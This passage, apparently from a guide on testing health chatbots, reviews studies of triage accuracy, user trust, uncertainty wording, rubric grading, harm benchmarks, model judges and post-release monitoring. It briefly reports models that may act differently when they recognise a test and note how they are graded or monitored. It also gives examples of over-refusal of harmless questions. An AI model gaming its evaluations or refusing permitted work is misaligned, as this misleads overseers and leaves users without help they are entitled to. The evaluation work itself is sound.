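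Part of the problem with the level of care was that the models themselves were right only 56.3% of the time on average, so even a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have gone wrong. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found overlapping accuracy ranges for this task, 57.8–76.0% for language models and 47.3–62.4% for lay people. The difficulty predates chatbots. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021), 5,000 US adults assessed cases before and after an internet search, which slightly improved their diagnoses but not their judgement of urgency.

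### Where the information was lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario. In conversation with participants, the figure was 65.7% for GPT-4o, 67.0% for Llama 3 and 73.2% for Command R+. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. On average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the full-scenario test and the models' suggestions to participants, then by at least another 34 between those suggestions and the participants' final answers.

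To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model would discuss. The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In the most extreme case, two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but only one got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

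The second loss is harder to fix by asking questions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. They would have done almost as well by picking from the model's suggestions at random. When a chatbot lists several possible causes without indicating which should decide the next step, it leaves a hard judgement to the user, who is poorly placed to make it.

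The scoring may explain some of this loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so people who wrote down only one condition were less likely to get a match. Someone who rightly chose the emergency department but wrote only "bad headache" would probably have got no credit for the condition.

Tests without real users would have missed these problems. Bean and colleagues repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patients, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results also didn't show which scenarios people would find easy. Medical exam questions were no better as a guide. In several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

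### Whether newer chatbots do better

All three models in the Oxford trial are now old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current products. There is good evidence that a chatbot can reduce the first loss by interviewing the user. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The users described their own symptoms. One version let them lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information.

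Some participants also reported a diagnosis from a clinician, which the researchers compared with the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses. One of the five matched in 77.5% of cases when the chatbot asked the standard questions that medical students learn, and in 72.1% when it chose its own. That difference was not statistically significant, but all four interviewing versions did better than the one led by the user. A developer therefore doesn't need a fixed questionnaire, as long as the chatbot asks the user questions.

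People also seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared a chatbot that asks for context with the model it was built from. They preferred the one that asked, even though it could take several messages to give its answer.

Neither study measured what people decided. A list of five diagnoses could make the second loss worse, because it gives the reader more to choose from. A Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, addresses this more directly. Its registry entry lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. According to Veeva's copy of the entry, participants assess an illness without help and then again with either DeepSeek or a search engine. The results should show whether a later model improves people's decisions and not only its own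 answers.

### Trust in weak answers

People may also follow a poor answer because they can't tell that it is poor. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them:

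| Answer | Judged valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

None of the differences between the doctors' answers and the low-accuracy ones was statistically significant. In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer and were right about half the time.

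*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025) is less alarming than its title. An answer could count as low accuracy if most of the physicians rated it "maybe", and those physicians knew that a model had written it. Six other physicians rated the model's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. The doctors' replies were also hasty and full of typing errors, which may have made readers trust them less. However, readers rated the weaker GPT-3 answers almost as highly as the better ones. GPT-3 is now outdated, but its answers averaged only about 40 words, and the much longer answers of current chatbots may impress readers more.

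A longer explanation can make readers more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers to general-knowledge questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In one experiment, the answers came with a long explanation, a short one or only a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. But when a random right answer was compared with a random wrong one, people had rated the right one higher only 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only the phrase, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who lengthens an answer to make it more complete should therefore check that the additions help people decide.

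### Saying "I'm not sure"

The experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But…* shows more precisely how a statement of uncertainty affects readers. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look anything up. The fictional AI search engine answered four of them correctly. It expressed uncertainty in a random half of its answers, so these statements did not indicate which answers were wrong.

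| What participants saw | Correct, all questions | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Some with "I'm not sure, but…" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Some with "It's not clear, but…" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Only the first-person phrase significantly raised overall accuracy compared with plain answers. It also made people less willing to use the system again, so a developer who judges phrases by user satisfaction might drop it despite the gain in accuracy.

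People without the AI did best because this AI was wrong half the time. A better one would help them. If a is the share of questions the AI gets right, and the rates in the table stay the same, plain answers beat having no AI when

88.5a + 33.0(1 − a) > 77.9a + 64.7(1 − a),

which means when a is above about 75%. With the first-person phrase, the threshold falls to about 58%. These are rough figures, because people might rely on a better system more and check it less.

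The phrase seems to have worked by prompting people to check other sources. Participants who saw the first-person phrase reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the uncertain answers and 23% of the others. Steyvers and colleagues found that when the wording of an answer reflected the model's internal confidence, people could judge better which answers were right, but their own answers didn't improve, apparently because they knew too little to find a better one. A chatbot that expresses doubt should therefore suggest a way to resolve it, such as asking a pharmacist.

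Readers also interpret the two phrases differently. About 21% of those who saw "I'm not sure" attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limits, compared with 7% of those who saw "It's not clear", who more often thought that the question was hard or the sources conflicted. This supports using GRADE's "the evidence is uncertain" for weak evidence and "I" for the chatbot's own limits, as in "I couldn't find your tablet's leaflet."

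More recent work suggests that a display of certainty also needs an explanation. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several such displays on medical questions. One participant complained, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined." Others trusted the AI without checking anything.

### What a readability score measures

Developers often check whether an answer is understandable with a formula. The best known is the Flesch Reading Ease score:

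score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words).

Higher scores mean easier text, and 60 to 70 is usually considered plain English. Take the instruction "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily." It has one sentence, seven words and nine syllables, so the score is

206.835 − 1.015 × 7 − 84.6 × (9 ÷ 7) ≈ 91,

which counts as very easy. Yet when Davis and colleagues tested this instruction on American patients in 2006, about 70% of those with limited reading skills could repeat it, but only about 35% could count out the right number of tablets for a day. The words are simple, but the reader has to multiply two by two. "Take two tablets in the morning and two in the evening" removes the sum, and it scores slightly lower, at 88.

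The Flesch formula counts only syllables and sentence breaks, so shuffling the words of a sentence doesn't change its score. "Sepsis" counts as an easy word because it is short, and "medication" as a hard one because it is long. The score also doesn't reflect that a "negative" test result sounds like bad news to some people. In experiments by Shekar and colleagues, the doctors' and GPT-3's answers had similar Flesch scores, but readers found GPT-3's easier to understand.

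Short sentences can do harm if they separate a rule from its exception. Splitting "You can take ibuprofen unless you take warfarin" into "You can take ibuprofen. Don't take it with warfarin" improves the readability score, but someone on warfarin who stops reading after the first sentence could take a dangerous combination. It is safer to put the exception first.

Researchers still often treat a good readability score as proof that people will understand a text. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, a review from June 2026, calls DeepSeek's ability to write easily understood material "empirically validated". It bases this on a related formula, which rated DeepSeek's texts at a low school grade level. Only one of the review's 105 articles on patient education was a randomised trial. A score can help writers find paragraphs to rewrite, but it doesn't measure whether anyone understood them.

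### Absolute and relative risk

Numbers can mislead people who understand every word. Suppose that 10 in 100 people like the user will have a heart attack in the next ten years, and that a drug lowers this to 8 in 100:

relative reduction = (10 − 8) ÷ 10 = 20%

absolute reduction = 10 − 8 = 2 in 100.

Suppose the drug also raises the risk of muscle pain from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. A seller can write that it "cuts heart attacks by 20% and causes muscle pain in only 1 extra person in 100". A critic can write that it "prevents 2 heart attacks in 100 people and doubles the risk of muscle pain". All four figures are correct, but each writer uses the larger-sounding figure for the effect they want to stress and the smaller-sounding one for the other.

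A chatbot should describe benefits and harms in the same format, for the same number of people and the same period: "If 100 people like you take this drug for ten years, about 2 avoid a heart attack, 8 have one anyway and 90 wouldn't have had one even without it. About 1 extra person gets muscle pain." If a source gives only the relative reduction, the chatbot has to multiply it by the risk without treatment to get the absolute reduction, as in the earlier hip fracture example. If it can't find that risk, it should say so.

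### A comprehension test

A developer can test whether people understand an answer before releasing the chatbot:

1. Write down what a reader should conclude from each answer, and which misreadings would be dangerous.
2. Set the pass mark.
3. Recruit people like the expected users, including some with limited reading skills and some who are reading in a second language.
4. Give each person a scenario and let them question the chatbot in their own words. Give a comparison group the same scenario and their usual sources.
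5. Ask what they would do now and how soon, how sure the evidence is, and what would change their plan.
6. Have two people score the replies without knowing which version of the chatbot each participant used.
7. Revise the answers that fail, and test them on new people.

The questions should be open, because "Did you understand?" invites a yes. The tablet study shows that even repeating an instruction correctly is weak evidence of understanding, so if the chatbot's answer includes a dose, participants should count it out.

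For the earlier reply about probiotics for a three-year-old on antibiotics, the scoring key might be:

| Question | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| What would you do now? | Continue the antibiotics, with or without probiotics | Give probiotics instead of the antibiotics |
| How sure is the evidence? | Fairly sure about diarrhoea, less sure about side effects | "It's proven" or "Nobody knows" |
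| What would change your plan? | A weak immune system or serious illness, which means asking the doctor first | "Nothing, they're harmless" |

The first row accepts a parent who decides against probiotics, because the test measures understanding and not obedience.

The developer has to set the pass mark before testing, because someone who already knows that 74% of readers passed may be tempted to decide that 70% was enough. Under EU guidance on medicine leaflets, 90% of readers should be able to find a piece of information and 90% of those should understand it, or 81% overall. To be reasonably sure that at least 80% of all users would understand, a developer needs 88 correct replies out of 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. Getting 80 correct is not enough, because the test group may by chance have understood better than users overall.

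Dangerous misreadings need a separate, stricter limit. If none of 100 parents would stop the antibiotics, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. That rate would be far too high for readers staying at home after the reply that tells a woman with asthma to go to an emergency department. If none of 300 readers makes that mistake, the highest plausible rate falls to about 1%.

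## Testing a health chatbot before and after release

Comprehension tests with people are slow, and a developer may change a chatbot's model, instructions or documents every few weeks. Any of these changes can affect the answers to thousands of questions, so most testing has to rely on automatic grading, with experts checking a sample.

### Grading answers with a rubric

A program can mark an exam question that has one right answer, but a worried message about chest pain has many acceptable replies. A rubric deals with this by scoring separately each thing that a reply should contain or avoid. The best-known test of this kind for health is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, a median of 11 per conversation. Models generated most of the conversations. A grading model, originally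 GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

score = points earned ÷ all positive points available.

Harmful content earns negative points. For the earlier message from a woman with asthma, suppose that reply 1 sends her to hospital and adds nothing else, while reply 2 tells her to see a doctor within two days but is otherwise thorough:

| Criterion | Points | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
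|---|---|---|---|
| Sends her to an emergency department now | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why repeated inhaler use is a warning | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Asks whether she can say a full sentence | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Tells her to stop using her inhaler | −8 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 10/25 = 40% | 15/25 = 60% |

The more dangerous reply gets the higher score. *ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring compensatory because points for one criterion can make up for failing another. An average is still useful for tracking progress, but a developer should mark criteria like the first one as essential and report separately how often answers fail them.

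HealthBench has seven themes. One covers emergencies and includes conversations where nobody needs urgent care, so a model can't do well by sending everyone to hospital. Another tests whether a model expresses uncertainty when there is reason for it. According to the news site The Decoder, the criteria measure accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and following instructions.

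Models have improved greatly on the emergency criteria. On HealthBench Consensus, a subset of criteria that at least two physicians had validated, OpenAI reports an error rate in high-stakes situations of 20.6% for GPT-4o and 0.4% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. By September 2026, the five models in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) all scored between 95.1 and 95.6 on this subset, so it no longer separates the company's best models. OpenAI thinks the full test is also close to the point where the remaining differences are mostly noise.

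### HealthBench Professional and the deduction for length

OpenAI recommends its newer test, HealthBench Professional, for measuring further progress. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, explain that the company selected the test's 525 conversations in stages from 15,079 real chats with clinicians, some of whom were trying to provoke bad answers. In OpenAI's experience, gains on this test predict gains on other tests better than gains on the original HealthBench do. But clinicians ask different questions from patients and can spot more mistakes, so the developer of a public chatbot needs the original test as well.

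Long answers have more chances to meet criteria, which means that a model can raise its score by adding material that few readers need. OpenAI therefore reports an adjusted score:

adjusted score = score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500.

An answer of 4,000 characters loses 5.9 points out of 100. Adding 500 characters pays only if they earn more than 1.47 points. These are the company's figures for HealthBench Professional, after a correction on 22 September:

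| Model | Score before adjustment | Average length in characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 | 3,389 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 | 3,618 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by 11.0 points before adjusting for answer length and 12.9 after, so longer answers don't explain its lead. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report a score of 43.7 for physicians' answers. Comparing the models' scores with this one doesn't show that the models would treat patients better than physicians would, because a rubric measures how many of the listed points a written answer covers.

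The adjustment also adds points to answers shorter than 2,000 characters. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, it adds 3.92 points for every 500 characters below that length, so an empty reply would get almost 16 points if the formula were applied literally. OpenAI doesn't tell the models about the adjustment, but a developer who trains a model on adjusted scores could teach it to leave out warnings. This is another reason to report the essential criteria separately.

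Scores from different documents are hard to compare even when they use the same adjustment. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a medical model, gives GPT-5.6 Sol 59.1 on HealthBench Professional, close to OpenAI's 60.5, but 41.2 on HealthBench Hard, where OpenAI reports 33.1. Length can't explain the gap, because Sol's answers averaged about 1,700 characters in both cases. The report tested the models without extended reasoning, but that would be more likely to lower a score than raise it. A different judge or different instructions are more likely causes. In the report's tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.8 on HealthBench Professional and 32.0 on HealthBench Hard.

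Comparing scores from different years is also risky. OpenAI reports unadjusted scores on the original HealthBench of 67.2 for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 56.9 for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Astra's score may be lower because its answers, which averaged only 1,760 characters, covered fewer criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that changes to policies, judges and data make safety test scores from different system cards hard to compare. To find out whether a new version is better, a developer should run the old one again under the same conditions.

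### NOHARM and the danger of leaving things out

A chatbot can have a good average score even if a few of its answers are very dangerous. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured the potential for harm directly. They started with 100 cases modelled on real written consultations in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice. For these cases, they listed 4,249 actions that a model might recommend, and three physicians rated each action from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

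Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools had the lowest rates and did not differ significantly from each other. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so a chatbot that refused every question would have done worse than any of the systems tested.

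In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wanted to continue taking the cancer drug nivolumab after a severe reaction to it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medicines. A specialist could see Gemini's mistake by reading its answer. But more than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or referral, which are harder to notice because everything the answer does say may be correct.

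The share of omissions is partly due to the test's design. The test required a complete consultation, and the automatic judge often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. The cases also came from doctors, so the rates don't apply directly to a public chatbot. Still, they show that for each test question, a developer needs to list what the answer must include before anyone sees the chatbot's reply.

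Some of the other findings concern how to run a test:

- Wu and colleagues wrote ten variants of each case, with added details that shouldn't change the advice. All the models did worse on the variants.
- A prompt that asked for complete recommendations helped the general models but made the clinical tools worse, perhaps because these already had carefully written instructions.
- When people tested products by hand, the scores were lower than in automated tests of the same systems, although the dates also differed. A developer should therefore test the finished product as well as the model behind it.
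- The researchers kept 70% of the cases private. Two models that they had deliberately exposed to the public cases and answers did almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones, so a gap between the two sets can reveal that a model has memorised the test.

The study also included a randomised experiment with 101 physicians. Help from GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they often left out its good suggestions, much as members of the public did in the Oxford trial.

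### How far to trust a model judge

HealthBench and NOHARM both use a model to compare answers with the physicians' criteria. Researchers usually check whether the model agrees with physicians as well as physicians agree with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested an open model, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 judgements about whether HealthBench answers met a criterion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672. Using another measure, Wu and colleagues also found a slightly higher score for their model judge (0.804) than for physicians (0.784).

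Matching the physicians is a modest standard when they disagree this often. Vague criteria make disagreement more likely, and a developer can often replace them with specific ones. For example, "tells her to go to an emergency department today" leaves less to the judge's interpretation than "shows appropriate urgency".

Good average agreement doesn't rule out a bias towards certain models. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, of the company TietAI, built a medical system on Google's Gemini models and tested it on HealthBench Professional. One version scored 66.0 when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge and 58.5 when GPT-5 was. This 7.5-point gap is larger than GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. The Gemini judge may have given higher scores to answers in its own family's style, or it may simply be more lenient. In NOHARM, OpenAI's models still scored highest with judges from Anthropic and Google, so the judge's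 family doesn't always change the ranking.

A simple error in the test software can matter almost as much. In 115 of the 525 conversations, the user asks a follow-up question. When the software passed on only the last message, the system lost 5 to 6 points because it lacked context, such as what a requested table should contain.

Repeating a test reduces the effect of random variation. *InclusionMed* (2026) averaged 4,200 grades for each model on HealthBench Professional, or eight per conversation. But repetition can't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) has a panel of models rate the harm itself, a task that NOHARM gives to physicians. A panel is quicker and cheaper, but its members may all make the same error about a medicine. For each release, a developer should have physicians grade a random sample of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.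 The physicians should also grade every answer that fails an essential criterion.

### An audit by human experts

Tiller and colleagues used expert raters instead of a model in an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, they asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated all 250 answers. An answer was problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

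HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that 49.6% of the chatbots' answers were problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly. The median score for the completeness of references was 40%, and the answers were as hard to read as texts for college graduates. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, in response to questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

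Some questions had a fixed set of possible answers, while others were open-ended and usually asked for a list. According to BMJ Group, the open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. A developer who tests only with multiple-choice questions would miss most such failures.

BMJ Group reports that 58% of Grok's answers in the audit were highly problematic, but AIhub says 58% were problematic to any degree, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. AIhub's version is more plausible. If BMJ Group's were correct, Grok would have produced 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the chatbots' overall quality didn't differ significantly.

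The audit put leading questions to old free versions, so its figure of 49.6% is not the error rate an ordinary user should expect today. The researchers acknowledge that such questions may have overstated the problem. Another test of the same generation of models used questions from patients seeking advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites its results, which ranged from 21.6% problematic answers for Claude to 43.2% for Llama.

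Newer audits are small and give mixed results. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers one wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement: four from Copilot, four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. No answer was potentially harmful, but all four chatbots wrote above the recommended reading level. In the rosacea study, 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, depending on the set of answers. That is far more than in the test with Cochrane reviews, possibly because the chatbots in that test could search the web.

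Because an audit of leading questions can't measure over-refusal, a developer also needs harmless questions that deserve a full answer.

### Choosing between two versions

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a chatbot on 950 harmless questions and 50 dangerous ones:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions refused | 114 of 950 (12%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
| Dangerous questions answered harmfully | 2 of 50 (4%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

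Version A refuses 95 more harmless questions and gives three fewer harmful answers. Since 95 ÷ 3 is about 32, A is better only if the harm from one harmful answer outweighs the benefit of about 32 lost answers. If the harm is 50 times the benefit, as in the earlier examples, the developer should choose A.

But 5% of the test questions are dangerous, and the share in real use may be much lower. If that share is d, the harm at which the two versions are equally good is

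0.10 × (1 − d) ÷ (0.06 × d)

times the benefit of an answer. The 0.10 is the difference in refusal rates and the 0.06 is the difference in harmful answers. With d at 5%, this gives the same 32. With d at 0.5%, it gives about 330, and the developer should choose B. The decision therefore depends on a number that the test can't supply, and the developer has to estimate it from real conversations.

The test is also too small to show that A is safer. The 95% interval for 2 failures out of 50 runs from about 1% to 14%, and for 5 failures out of 50 from about 4% to 21%. Even if B failed on the same two questions as A and on three more, chance alone would produce a three-to-none split one time in four. The difference in refusals is clear, with 95% intervals of about 10% to 14% and 1% to 3%.

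The developer needs about 280 dangerous questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 4% and 10%. Each question must be a different case. In NOHARM, results on variants of the same case were strongly correlated, between 0.5 and 0.85, where 1 means that extra variants add no information. At those values, 28 cases in ten wordings each provide only about as much information as 32 to 51 separate questions.

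While collecting more cases, the developer can read the failures, which may show how to build a version better than both. Cruz and Rey-Blanco added a check for dangerous combinations of a medicine and a patient's condition, such as loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, for someone with a fever. When they applied the check to every task, the score on 50 conversations fell by 13.8 points, because the system began refusing educational questions that only named a medicine. They then limited the check to texts that tell a patient what to take. If most of version A's 114 refusals come from one filter, a similar change might remove them without adding harmful answers.

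The harmless questions should look like ordinary ones, with the difficult prompts from Health-ORSC-Bench in a separate group. The test should also let the chatbot answer in its own words, since the answer format alone can change its advice.

### Sampling conversations after release

The developer chooses the questions for tests before release, and these may differ from what users ask. OpenAI builds its main safety tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and notes that the error rates on these tests don't represent average use. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra tracks cases where the model mentions in its working notes how it will be graded or monitored. Developers can check for both problems by reviewing real conversations after release.

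A developer can ask reviewers to read a random sample of conversations each week, with names and other identifying details removed. The reviewers should look for the same set of failures each time so that the weeks are comparable. The physicians who compared answers for OpenAI looked for problems such as missed warning signs, failures to ask for missing facts and advice that didn't fit local health care. Even a sample of a few hundred conversations can easily miss rare failures, so automated monitors have to search for those.

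Monitors make mistakes too. Suppose that 1% of answers contain a factual error, and that a monitor flags 90% of these and 2% of the sound answers. In 10,000 answers, it flags 90 with errors and 198 without. The flagged rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flags are false alarms. If the developer knows how often the monitor is wrong, the true rate can be recovered:

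true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

= (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 1%.

People have to review samples of both flagged and unflagged answers to estimate the detection and false alarm rates. With this monitor, even a chatbot that made no errors would get 200 flags, a fall of only 31%. OpenAI reported in June that flagged health answers had fallen by 71%. If the monitor, its false alarm rate and the mix of questions stayed the same, this therefore suggests that false alarms made up at most 29% of OpenAI's original flags.

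### Incident reports and retesting

Some harm, like the bromide poisoning, may never appear in the conversation, so a health chatbot should have a simple way for users, relatives and doctors to report it. With the user's permission, the report should include the conversation, the date, the model version, the system prompt and any retrieved documents, because the developer may not be able to reproduce the answer without them. Developers can't use these reports to estimate how common a problem is, because most people who are harmed won't send one.

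Each confirmed incident should become a group of permanent test questions. For bromide, the group could include questions from someone who wants to replace table salt, someone who has already eaten sodium bromide and someone who uses it for cleaning, to check that fixing the answer to one doesn't make the others worse.

The developer should run the whole collection again whenever the model, system prompt, filters or documents change, including when an outside supplier updates the model. Copilot's decline in the disinformation tests shows that a later version can be less safe. To limit this risk, the developer can release a new version to a small share of users first and keep the old one ready. The developer should also decide beforehand which results would mean going back to the old version, such as any new failure on an essential emergency criterion.

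A chatbot needs retesting when a medical guideline changes, even if the software hasn't, and the rubric may need correcting too. Before 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended routine mammograms from the age of 50. A rubric from that time would now penalize a chatbot for correctly giving the starting age as 40. If each criterion includes a link to its guideline and the date, a program can find every question that a new guideline affects, and a physician can update the criteria before the next test.
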